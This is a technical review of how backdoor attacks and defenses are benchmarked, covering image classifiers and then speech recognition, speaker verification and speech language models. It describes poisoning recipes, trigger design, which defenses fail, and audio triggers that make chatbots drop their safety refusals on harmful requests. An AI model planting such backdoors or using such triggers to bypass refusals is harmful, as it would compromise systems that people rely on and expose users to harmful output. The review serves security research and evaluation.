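# Backdoor benchmarks beyond supervised image classification

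## How backdoors are measured, and what image-classifier benchmarks concluded

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input carries a trigger, such as a patch on a photograph, a phrase in a text or a sound in a recording. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Research on backdoors started with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and most standardized comparisons of attacks and defenses still concern them. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image generators, cautions that conclusions from classifiers may not apply to generative models. Judging whether those conclusions apply to generators or any other kind of model requires knowing what they were and how firmly they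 held for image classifiers.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images from classes other than airplane, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and changes the label to "airplane". A network trained on the whole training set learns the ten classes, but also learns that a white square in that corner means "airplane". The white square is the trigger, airplane is the target class, and the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered, is 1%.

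Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 unpatched test images that the network labels correctly, so 9,300 correct labels give 93%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 93.9% for an untampered network on the same data, so the backdoor would lower accuracy by less than a percentage point. To measure the attack success rate, the tester stamps the patch on test images and counts how many the network classifies as airplanes. The tester must exclude the 1,000 real airplanes from this count. If the network classifies 8,550 of the remaining 9,000 images as airplanes, the attack success rate is 95%.

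Counting the real airplanes would inflate the scores of weak attacks. A network with no backdoor recognizes nearly all of them, with or without the patch, so it would score almost 10%. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early evaluation platform, defines the success rate as successful trials divided by total trials. In its tables, attacks that fail outright score 10 to 12% on ten-class data and 1% on data with a hundred classes. Either counting target-class images or random guessing would produce such a floor, so a score of 10% on ten classes means the attack had no effect.

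### Attackers, attacks and defenses

Two kinds of attacker could have produced the network in the example. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but does not run the training, for instance by posting doctored pictures that a company later collects. In training control, the attacker runs the training or edits the weights, then hands over a finished model. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a suite that spans images, text and audio, counts direct editing of the model as a third type. A defender who gathered poisoned data can still inspect it, while one who downloaded a model has only the model to examine. An attacker who runs the training can also shape the trigger and the weights together, which a data poisoner cannot do.

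The attack in the example is dirty-label because anyone looking through the 500 images would see trucks labeled "airplane". A clean-label attack changes no labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and relies on the network to associate the pattern with the class. The size of the target class therefore limits the poison rate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so a clean-label attack targeting that class can poison at most 10% of the training set.

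Four attacks recur throughout the literature, and the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, describes them all. BadNets, the earliest, adds a small fixed patch to the image, as in the worked example. Blended mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image; BackdoorBench uses a Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% strength. SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, which makes it a clean-label attack. WaNet bends the image slightly with a fixed warp. It requires control of training, because the attacker also trains the network so that only this warp triggers the backdoor.

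The recurring defenses are more varied, and each relies on a guess about how backdoors behave. One uses the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's output can change when its input changes slightly.

| Defense | What the defender needs | What the defender does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The poisoned training set and a model trained on it | Splits the feature vectors of each class into clusters, discards the suspicious smaller one, retrains | In the target class, poisoned and clean examples form two groups |
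| STRIP | The model and some clean inputs | Blends a suspect input with clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary | A trigger dominates the blend, so the predictions stay unusually certain |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some clean inputs | Searches, class by class, for the smallest change that sends all other inputs there; then repairs the model | The trigger is a shortcut, so the target class needs an abnormally small change |
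| Anti-backdoor learning | The poisoned training set and control of training | Isolates the examples whose loss (the training error) looks like poison early on, then trains the model to unlearn them | Models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones |
| Fine-tuning | The model and a small clean set | Trains further on the clean set | Clean training weakens the backdoor |
| Fine-pruning | The model and a small clean set | Removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes | The backdoor occupies spare neurons |
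| Lipschitz-based pruning | The model alone | Removes channels with a high Lipschitz constant | The backdoor sits in unusually sensitive channels |

Neural Cleanse is the best-known trigger inversion defense. Such defenses search for a small input change that would make a model give the same output for every input.

### What the suites standardized

Before these suites existed, each new attack or defense was tested with its own data, trigger and baselines, so the published numbers were hard to compare. *TrojanZoo* put eight attacks and 14 defenses on one platform with 16 metrics and a shared definition of a trigger (its size, transparency and pattern). It focuses on victims who reuse a ready-made model, so it leaves out defenses that only purge training data. It trains ten backdoored models per setting and tests each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. TrojAI, a contest platform from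 the same period, supplied over 10,000 backdoored models, but only for testing detectors against attacks hidden from contestants.

The first *BackdoorBench* standardized the rest of the procedure. Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks, each undefended and against nine defenses, at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10% (50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10), on four datasets and five network designs, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. They used the values each method's original paper recommended or, if it gave none, values that reproduced its published result, and did not retune them for each setting. Applying the same rule to every method is fair in one sense, but it makes a defense that needs careful tuning look worse than it would in expert hands. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended *BackdoorBench* to 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reported 11,492 evaluations. *BackdoorBox* (2023) is more a toolbox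 than a comparison. It gives researchers one consistent Python interface to attacks and defenses, and lists text and federated learning (many parties training one model together) as future work.

Six conclusions from this work can serve as reference claims for other settings. Several are too strong as commonly stated, so the versions below are limited to what the evidence supports.

### Claim 1: a small, solid patch at a 1 to 10% poison rate usually succeeds

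Pang and colleagues tested an opaque 3-by-3-pixel BadNets patch with 1% of the data poisoned. The attack's success rate was 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224-by-224-pixel images. Enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels made little difference, adding less than ten percentage points for most attacks, and a single opaque pixel was often enough.

Visibility made a large difference. At 80% transparency, the 3-by-3 patch reached 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On the ImageNet selection, even a 7-by-7 patch reached only 11.4% at that transparency, which is the floor. Control over training also matters. BadNets reached 72.4% when Pang and colleagues mixed trigger images into every training batch, but 59.3% when they only scattered them through the dataset, which is all a data poisoner can do.

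Clean-label attacks, in which the attacker doesn't change any labels, are the clearest exception to the familiar success rates near 100%. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested two hard-to-spot backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 in transfer learning, where the victim adapts a pretrained network. The attacks succeeded in 5.0% and 10.0% of cases, even when the attacker knew the victim's network. So the rates near 100% come from conditions that favor the attacker, with a plainly visible pattern and labels the attacker can change. Control over labels is the assumption most likely to fail outside supervised image classification, because some models train without labels.

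### Claim 2: without a defense more poison brings more success, and with one it can bring less

In the 2024 *BackdoorBench*, attacks on undefended models generally succeed more often as the poison rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. The same holds under defenses that filter the training set, presumably because an imperfect filter misses more poisoned samples when there are more of them. But Wu and colleagues found that under fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, attack success first rises with the poison rate and then drops sharply.

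They explain the drop with a clean-label patch attack. At a 5% poison rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and barely changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more and removed the backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning also worked better at the higher rate on the same attack. Of the 500 training images it isolated as suspicious, none were poisoned at the 5% rate and all were poisoned at 10%.

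At 10%, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 stamps every training image of the target class, so the network is never trained on an unstamped one. That alone could account for much of the fall from 99% to 92%. But Wu and colleagues also observed the rise and fall on two network designs for BadNets, which is not a clean-label attack, under a method closely related to fine-tuning. On a third design, DenseNet-161, success kept rising. Repeating the main experiments with five random seeds barely changed most of the curves.

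The choice of which images to poison matters more when few are poisoned. With 1% poisoned, choosing images at random, or choosing those for which a clean model gives similar scores to two classes, generally worked better than the other selection rules that the 2024 edition compares. With 10% poisoned, the rules performed similarly.

All of this assumes central training, in which one party trains on all the data. If a hundred participants each train on their own data and pool the results, an attacker may poison most of one participant's data but almost none of the total, so there is no longer a single poison rate.

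### Claim 3: poisoned examples usually separate in feature space, but defenders cannot rely on it

The last layers of a classifier turn each image into a vector of features. Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups among these vectors. Pang and colleagues measured something close to it. They compared the neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to clean inputs with those that respond most to triggered inputs, and computed one minus the overlap between the two sets. The result was 0.03 for a clean model, so the patch changed almost nothing, and between 0.54 and 0.65 for the backdoored models. The shift in the backdoored models was large but partial, since at BadNets' value of 0.59 the two sets still have 41% of their combined neurons in common. The lowest value came from an attack designed specifically to make the two kinds of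 input indistinguishable, which reduced the shift only slightly.

Poisoned examples may form a distinct group on average and still be hard to remove. In the 2024 *BackdoorBench*, attack success keeps rising with the poison rate under both activation clustering and spectral signatures, a related filter that looks for outlying directions in the feature vectors. Evidently, enough poisoned examples get past each filter for the model to learn the backdoor.

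How clearly poisoned examples separate from clean ones during training also varies by attack. Anti-backdoor learning relies on poisoned examples being easier to learn. Wu and colleagues found that, for Blended and SIG, the loss on poisoned examples did fall much faster than the loss on clean examples in most cases. For BadNets it sometimes fell more slowly, which is awkward for the theory because BadNets is the oldest and simplest attack. They suspect that the random alterations applied to images during training disturb its small trigger patch.

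The claim that poisoned examples cluster in feature space depends on labels and on examples being independent. Activation clustering looks for two groups within one class, so it needs classes to begin with. One defense in the 2022 *BackdoorBench* is based on the premise that supervised training causes the clustering, so it first trains the feature layers without labels. Independence holds for photographs, because the features of one don't depend on the others. But when records are linked and a model computes each record's features partly from its neighbors, a poisoned record also changes the features of the clean records next to it.

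### Claim 4: trigger inversion exposes many patch backdoors and misses attacks built differently

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. Suppose the median patch size is 60 pixels, the median deviation is 12, and the patch for "airplane" is 9 pixels. The anomaly index is the distance from the median divided by the median deviation, so "airplane" scores (60 − 9) / 12 = 4.25. Anything above 2 counts as suspicious.

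Neural Cleanse scored six of the eight attacks in *TrojanZoo* above that threshold. BadNets scored highest, at 3.08. The weakest of the six, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, averaged 2.12 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some individual models will have passed as clean. Of the two attacks it missed, one optimizes the trigger and the weights together to disturb the model as little as possible, and scored 1.66. The other attaches an extra module to an unmodified network, and scored 0.04 because the original network contains no shortcut to find. DeepInspect, a method from the same family that generates candidate triggers with a second network, stayed below 1 for all eight attacks.

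A defense can correctly detect a backdoor without finding the actual trigger. For BadNets, the patch that Neural Cleanse reconstructed had an overlap of 0.55 with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection can also depend on the random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated their Neural Cleanse runs with five seeds, it detected the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others. The attack success rate fell sharply after a detection and stayed high otherwise, so averaging over such runs gives a rate that is not typical of any of them.

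The procedure depends on a fixed set of classes. With ten classes, it runs ten searches and produces ten numbers, one of which can stand out. An encoder that outputs feature vectors has no list of classes to search, and a model that writes text has far too many possible outputs to search one by one.

### Claim 5: a little clean data removes BadNets, but not every simple backdoor

In *TrojanZoo*, fine-pruning cut the success rate of BadNets by 82.9 points, from 93.3% to about 10%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. But it cut the success rates of the two attacks that spread their optimization over all neurons by only 27 to 28 points, leaving both above 70%. Adversarial retraining, in which the defender trains the model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, cut every attack's success rate by more than 80 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

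The effect of fine-tuning also depends heavily on how much of the network the defender retrains. When Pang and colleagues retrained only the final classifier, a BadNets backdoor still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 30.4% when they retrained all layers. The attack designed to survive fine-tuning still succeeded 95.3% of the time after full retraining.

Simple attacks are not always easy to remove. Blended is hardly more complicated than BadNets and dates from the same early period, yet in the 2024 *BackdoorBench* most defenses do well against BadNets on all four datasets and poorly against Blended on all four. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend Blended as a strong baseline. They also found that most defenses weaken considerably on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of their datasets, with 200 classes, so confident claims based on CIFAR-10 seem premature.

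In these experiments, "a little clean data" means 5% of the training set, or 2,500 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. The defender also needs to be able to retrain the model and to know what task it is for. Central training on labeled data guarantees both conditions. Someone who builds on a public encoder without knowing its training data, or who is one of many participants in joint training, may meet neither condition.

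### Claim 6: attack success rate and clean accuracy describe an attack but do not rank methods

Most papers report little beyond these two numbers. Pang and colleagues argued that this is insufficient, and their results show that a third measurement can reverse the ranking of attacks. On CIFAR-10, two heavily optimized attacks reached 100% success and BadNets reached 94.5%. When the attacker prepared the model on the ImageNet subset and the victim adapted it to CIFAR-10, BadNets still succeeded 77.0% of the time, while the other two dropped to 10.0% and 14.3%. BadNets was also harder to detect. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the STRIP detector caught 91% and 99% of the triggered inputs from the two optimized attacks but only 7% of those from BadNets. However, after Pang and colleagues adapted the more detectable of the two optimized attacks to evade STRIP, its detection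 rate fell by more than 85 percentage points.

For defenses, the missing quantity is what happens to a triggered image after the backdoor stops working. Take the network from the worked example, and suppose that a defense brings the attack success rate down from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Of the 9,000 stamped images, 450 still go to "airplane". The other 8,550 might return to their proper classes or land in wrong ones. *BackdoorBench* therefore records robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Say that it rises from 4% to 60%, so that 35% of the images end up in some third class. Wu and colleagues combine such figures into two scores. The defense effectiveness rate adds one to the drop in attack success, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy, and halves the result:

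(0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935

The robust improvement rate does the same with the gain in robust accuracy:

(0.56 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.765

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5 on both measures. The defense in the example looks excellent at disabling the backdoor but mediocre at restoring the right answer, and attack success rate and clean accuracy would have shown only that it disables the backdoor. The gap between disabling and restoring widens with the number of classes across the four datasets, which range from CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, to Tiny ImageNet, with 200.

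All these scores require a one-step output that can be marked right or wrong immediately. A classifier produces a single label, which can be counted without dispute. For a paragraph, an image or a long series of actions, evaluators must first define what counts as the attacker's outcome, and the success rate depends partly on that definition.

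## Speech commands, speaker verification and speech language models

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second for speech, and an audio trigger can be any repeatable change to those readings. Some triggers add a sound to the speech, such as a steady tone, a keyboard click or an ultrasonic tone too high for people to hear, much as BadNets adds a patch to an image. Others alter the speech itself by shifting its pitch, changing its rhythm, style or emotional tone, or adding the echo of a particular room. These changes affect the whole clip, much as WaNet's warp affects a whole image.

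In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced seven attacks of both kinds. Each succeeded at least 95.8% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But the poison rate was 20%, twice the highest rate in *BackdoorBench*, so these results give little evidence of how well the attacks would work if an attacker could alter only a few recordings.

### What a trigger has to survive

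A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. At 16,000 readings per second (16 kHz), the highest frequency is 8 kHz, which most people can hear. Ultrasound starts at around 20 kHz, so it either disappears from such a recording or turns into a lower tone. Wang and colleagues report 100% success for an "ultrasonic" trigger on datasets recorded at 16 kHz. Unless they converted the recordings to a higher rate first, the tone that reached the model was below 8 kHz and probably audible.

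Many audio systems scale each clip to a standard loudness before extracting features, which erases any trigger that consists of a change in volume. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tried five kinds of trigger on audio language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as input. Changing the speed of the speech worked every time on their own test set, while changing the volume worked 4.9% of the time. They conclude that the models are insensitive to volume, though scaling each clip would produce the same result. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, had already left loudness out of their trigger designs because they thought it varied too little to carry a backdoor.

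The trigger's position matters because speech systems often train on slices of longer recordings. An attacker who doesn't control the slicing cannot be sure that a trigger at the end of a recording will appear in any slice. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) therefore places its clicks at random points.

Playing audio through the air adds distortion from the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Wang and colleagues played clips containing triggers in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones, with 30 recordings for each combination of attack and task. In speaker recognition, all three attacks worked every time. In spoken command recognition, an environmental sound worked every time, a room echo 28 times out of 30 and a steady tone 27 times. These results suggest that the attacks can survive playback, but 30 recordings per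 combination in one room is a small test.

### How researchers measure stealth

For a trigger that adds sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the trigger in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / trigger power)

At a speech-to-trigger ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the trigger have equal power. The speech has about twice the trigger's power at 3 dB and a hundred times its power at 20 dB. Fortier and colleagues set their clicks at 0 dB relative to the average recording, so listeners would hear them, but the sound of a pen or keyboard in the background is unlikely to seem out of place.

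Even this simple scale can cause confusion. In describing their set-up, Fortier and colleagues equate −3 dB with a trigger about twice as strong as the speech. By that definition, the quieter click worked better in one experiment, where success rose from 84.8% at −3 dB to 93.3% at +3 dB. Yet they conclude that louder triggers work better. Most likely, their scale measures the trigger relative to the speech, so +3 dB is the louder click.

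Signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of how noticeable a trigger is if it transforms the speech. Raising the pitch changes nearly every sample in the clip, so the measured noise is very high even if the result sounds natural. The alternative is a listening test, in which people try to pick out the triggered clips from a mixture of clean and triggered ones. Cai and colleagues raise the pitch of the whole clip and then insert a short, high-pitched signal at its loudest point, because a loud sound masks a quieter one nearby.

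"Stealth" has other meanings in this literature. Fortier and colleagues use it to mean unchanged performance on clean inputs, and Lin and colleagues use it to mean a training loss that looks normal. A backdoor could meet both definitions and still have a trigger that any listener would notice.

### Keyword spotting and speaker identification

Keyword spotting assigns a short audio clip to one of a fixed list of words. A common version of the Google Speech Commands dataset has 12 classes: ten commands, silence and "unknown word". Testers can calculate the attack success rate as they would for CIFAR-10. Speaker identification works the same way, with people as the classes.

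Fortier and colleagues used speaker identification on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 speakers, to test how many backdoors fit into one model. For each target speaker, they chose a separate group of other speakers, added a distinctive 220-millisecond click to 20% of the group's recordings, and relabeled those recordings as the target. With one target, this altered 1,062 training segments, or 0.85% of the total. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, and clean accuracy was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for an untampered model. In image classifiers, a small, solid trigger works when about 1% of the training data is poisoned, and this result suggests that the same holds for speech.

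The average success rate was 75.4% with 20 targets and 66.0% with 50, where individual targets ranged from 50% to 93%. Fortier and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of targets. This explanation is reasonable up to 20 targets, because each target had roughly a thousand poisoned segments throughout. But the 50-target model used the same 20,700 poisoned segments as the 20-target model, or only 414 per target, so the decline from 20 to 50 targets could be due to having fewer poisoned segments for each backdoor.

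They also trained a model with one click for all 20 targets. Its average success rate was 5.1%, and in another 94.7% of cases the model predicted one of the other 19 targets. The click almost always activated a backdoor, but it didn't indicate which target the attacker wanted. For an attacker who only needed to be mistaken for somebody on an approved list, the success rate would be 99.8%.

### Speaker verification

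A bank that checks callers by voice must accept or reject each caller's claim to be a particular customer. That customer was probably not in the system's training data. When customers enroll, the system turns a few of their recordings into a voiceprint, a feature vector that summarizes the voice. It later compares the caller's voiceprint with the stored one and accepts the claim if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

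A backdoor attack on speaker verification succeeds when the system falsely accepts an attacker who plays the trigger while claiming to be someone else, since there is no target class. False acceptances also occur without a trigger, and lowering the acceptance threshold produces more of them while reducing false rejections of real customers. Clean accuracy is replaced by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A lower equal error rate is better.

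Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, provide the numbers for a worked example. Their untampered verifier had an equal error rate of 7.8% on the LibriSpeech dataset. Out of 1,000 genuine callers and 1,000 ordinary impostors, it would wrongly reject 78 of the first group and wrongly accept 78 of the second. They then compared two attacks, each of which the poisoned model accepted for every enrolled speaker:

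- After the MASTERKEY attack, the equal error rate was 8.1%, or 81 mistakes in each group. The verifier's owner would hardly notice.
- After a BadNets-style attack with a single tone, it was 23.5%, or 235 mistakes in each group. This verifier lets in almost one ordinary impostor in four.

Both attacks have a 100% success rate, but the second breaks the verifier rather than hiding a backdoor in it. The same single-tone attack never succeeded on another dataset, TIMIT.

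MASTERKEY was an early attempt to impersonate people whose voices the attacker has never heard. Guo and colleagues computed a voice as close as possible to those of all the training speakers, using a stand-in model because the attacker can't see the real one. They synthesized about three seconds of speech in that voice and added it to every speaker's training data, at a rate of 15 seconds per 100 seconds of audio. The trigger is a complete utterance rather than a patch added to another input. They fine-tuned six pretrained verifiers on the poisoned data and tested them on 310 speakers excluded from training. With a standard verification loss, the attack's success rate ranged from 72.4% to 100%.

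Poisoning does not account for all of that success. Before any tampering, the VGG-M verifier accepted the trigger for 52.2% of speakers and the ECAPA verifier for 64.1%, because the trigger is a voice designed to resemble everyone's. Poisoning raised ECAPA's rate by 15.5 points to 79.6% and ResNet-34's from 0% to 72.4%, so the backdoor had a much smaller effect on ECAPA even though its final rate was higher.

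The same correction changes the results at low poison rates. Guo and colleagues report attack success above 40% in three of four models with only 1% poison. One of the three is VGG-M, whose success varied between 43% and 87.5% as they changed the poison rate, and the low end of that range is below its score with no poison. The other two, ResNet-50 and AERT, scored 4.7% and 0% without poison, so 1% poison did raise their attack success. In the fourth model, the attack stopped working entirely below a 9% poison rate.

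The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the trigger from up to a meter away, with success rates mostly above 80%. Over real phone calls, the success rate averaged above 60%. Telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, so Guo and colleagues built that loss and some noise into the poisoned audio. Without this step, success over the phone dropped markedly.

Fortier and colleagues are less optimistic about attacking speakers outside the training data. They reused their 20-target identification model for verification, pairing each target speaker with the most similar person in a separate test set. Most of these attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then trained a new model on the 20 most similar pairs they could find, and several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, though some still failed. This second experiment requires the attacker to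 have the victims' voiceprints before poisoning the data. Most people's nearest match in the training data was also only moderately similar, so such close pairs are rare.

They add that an older method, which assigns different triggers to clusters of similar voices, did not work on VoxCeleb2. MASTERKEY uses one central voice instead of clusters, but Guo and colleagues tested it only on datasets with 630 and 921 speakers. Whether it would work on a dataset as large and varied as VoxCeleb2 is unknown.

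### Defenses from image classification

Guo and colleagues found that activation clustering on speaker verifiers detected every poisoned example from the older cluster-based attack, which uses pure tones. It detected only 28% of MASTERKEY's poisoned examples at a 15% poison rate, and 8% at a 2% rate. MASTERKEY's poisoned voiceprints lie in the middle of everyone else's, so they don't form a separate group.

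The voiceprints of the poisoned recordings lie very close together. Guo and colleagues averaged all the voiceprints in a dataset and removed the recordings nearest to that average, which caught all 50 poisoned recordings among 2,550 without discarding a clean one. The filter depends on knowing how the attacker built the trigger, and an attacker who moved the voice slightly away from the average might evade it.

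Wang and colleagues tested detectors that examine one input at a time, without access to the model's internals. They compared four methods from image research with their own, STEP, on a speaker-identification model with 251 speakers. The score in the table is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random triggered clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50.

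| Detector | What it expects of a triggered input | Average over seven attacks | Steady tone | Emotional tone | Room echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The prediction survives mixing with other inputs | 90.4 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
| NEO | Covering one region removes the trigger | 49.6 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| SCALE-UP | The prediction survives amplification | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| TeCo | The prediction stays consistent under noise and other damage | 22.8 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
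| STEP | The prediction is unusually stable or unusually fragile | 97.9 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 95.7 |

SCALE-UP fails when a model's preprocessing scales each clip back to a standard loudness, because this cancels the detector's amplification. It scored above 98 on a speaker verifier whose code omits that step, so its approach may still be valid for audio.

NEO covers 100 milliseconds at a time, and Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to triggers that fill the whole clip. This explanation makes sense for room echo and emotional tone but is less convincing for the additive sounds, since they describe those as localized patterns and NEO did no better on them.

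TeCo scored 4.8 on the room-echo attack, which is far from random, because reversing its decisions would give 95.2. Room echo is a fragile trigger, so damaging the clip often breaks it, while predictions for clean clips are steadier than the method assumes. But TeCo scored 85.4 on the ultrasonic attack, so a defender who reversed its decisions would miss that attack.

STEP mixes a clip with other speech 15 times and looks for a prediction that hardly ever changes. It also applies 11 distortions, such as added noise, a different room or a change of speed, and looks for a prediction that changes too easily. The detector learns normal behavior from clean recordings and flags departures in either direction. On room echo, mixing alone scored only 58.1 and distortion alone scored 94.0, but mixing did better on the steady tone.

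The detector's equal error rate averages 4.5% and is unrelated to a speaker verifier's equal error rate. At that setting, a service receiving 10,000 clean requests a day would get about 450 false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about STEP. They argue that such an attacker would face conflicting demands, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion also tends to dominate a mixture. This is plausible, but similar arguments have proved wrong when attackers tuned their triggers to a particular detector.

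### Transcription and speech language models

A transcription system produces a sentence, so a tester first has to choose the sentence the attacker wants. Testers measure clean performance by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the system writes "turn the kitchen lights", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

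Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, count an attack as successful only if the output matches "This is a malicious sentence." exactly. A transcript missing one word of the phrase would count as a failure, although it might serve the attacker just as well. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, and the word error rate on clean speech was 2.1%, slightly lower than the untampered model's 2.5%.

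To replace a whole transcript, Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the click trigger throughout the recording, at intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. But repetition lowered success by about 10% when the model's task was to name the speaker's emotion, so a trigger length that suits one speech task may not suit another.

This experiment uses a speech language model with three parts. An audio encoder turns sound into features, a connector converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often assemble such systems from ready-made parts, so Fortier and colleagues asked which part carries the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

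| Where the poison entered | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Poisoned encoder reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Poisoned connector reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
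| Poisoned language model reused, other parts trained on clean data | 0.0 | 17.2 |

Poisoning the encoder alone is almost enough for either backdoor to work. Protecting the encoder is not enough to prevent the attacks, since both still succeeded 91.0% of the time when the encoder was clean and frozen and the other two parts were trained on poisoned data. The language model looks harmless in the transcription column, but Fortier and colleagues trained only small add-on adapters and left its main weights unchanged. Retraining the whole language model might give a different result.

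The last three rows show how far a backdoor spreads when someone downloads a poisoned component. The dataset has six emotions, so random guessing would pick the target emotion, "angry", about 17% of the time, and the figures of 17.2% and 19.1% show almost no effect. Only the emotion backdoor in the encoder clearly survived. Backdoors for age and gender did not survive the same test. Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training overrides a backdoor that plainly contradicts the right answer, such as a false transcript. Emotions are more ambiguous, and "angry" can be a believable label for a frightened voice. This explanation fits the results, but a single surviving task is weak evidence for it.

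Poisoned speech examples can be separated in latent space, but whether activation clustering isolates them depends on the number of groups. The standard method, which uses two groups, did not isolate the poisoned examples in any of the four tasks. In three tasks, it mainly separated men from women, because gender is a stronger feature of the recordings than the trigger. With four groups, one group captured the poisoned examples in every task, but a defender would not know how many groups to use or which one to discard.

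### Triggers that switch off refusals

Lin and colleagues studied attacks on a chatbot's safety training. The backdoored model answers harmful spoken requests that the clean model refuses, provided the recording contains the trigger. Their benchmark, AudioSafe, has 2,000 items in nine risk categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They poisoned 5% of its training portion (at most 100 examples) and tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

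Triggers based on speed or emotion succeeded every time. Across the three models, background noise succeeded 88.7% of the time on average and accent 51.1%. The accent trigger succeeded 78.2% of the time on MiniCPM-o, compared with 34.3% and 40.7% on the other two.

Clean accuracy here is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the accent trigger succeeded 53.0% of the time. But clean accuracy was only 54.7%, which means the models also failed to refuse about 45% of requests without the trigger. Most of the trigger's apparent success therefore comes from a general weakening of refusals.

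Neither of the two defenses tested is a general solution. A filter that keeps only human speech cut the noise trigger's success rate from 88.7% to 1.3%, but the speed trigger still worked 83.3% of the time because it is part of the speech. Blending the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model nearly eliminated the emotion trigger, but it also reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's clean accuracy to between 0.1% and 22%, depending on the trigger. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes attacks on such models as mature and defenses as underdeveloped.

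### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

AudioSafe gives future studies a common set of requests, but it only tests whether a chatbot stops refusing. *BackdoorMBTI* covers audio classification alongside images and text. None of the speaker-recognition studies above uses a shared benchmark suite, and their experimental conditions differ in almost every respect.

| | Guo and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues, multi-target | Wang and colleagues |
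|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Verifying people absent from training | Identifying one of 5,994 speakers | Identifying one of 251 speakers |
| Dataset | TIMIT and LibriSpeech | VoxCeleb2 | LibriSpeech |
| Poison rate | 15% of each speaker's audio, by duration | 0.85 to 16.6% of all segments | 20% of the training data |
| Trigger length | About 3 seconds | 0.22 seconds | Varies; the whole clip for at least three attacks |
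| What counts as success | Similarity above 0.75 to the claimed speaker | The model names the target speaker | The model gives the target label |
| Success rate | 70.7 to 100% | 66.0 to 97.5% on average, at 0 dB | 95.8 to 100% |

MASTERKEY's best result of 100%, compared with 97.5% for a click, does not show that it is the stronger attack. The click was about a fourteenth as long as MASTERKEY's trigger and, in that experiment, altered less than 1% of the data, but it had a known target in the training set. Even the two studies that use LibriSpeech use different portions of it, with 921 and 251 speakers.

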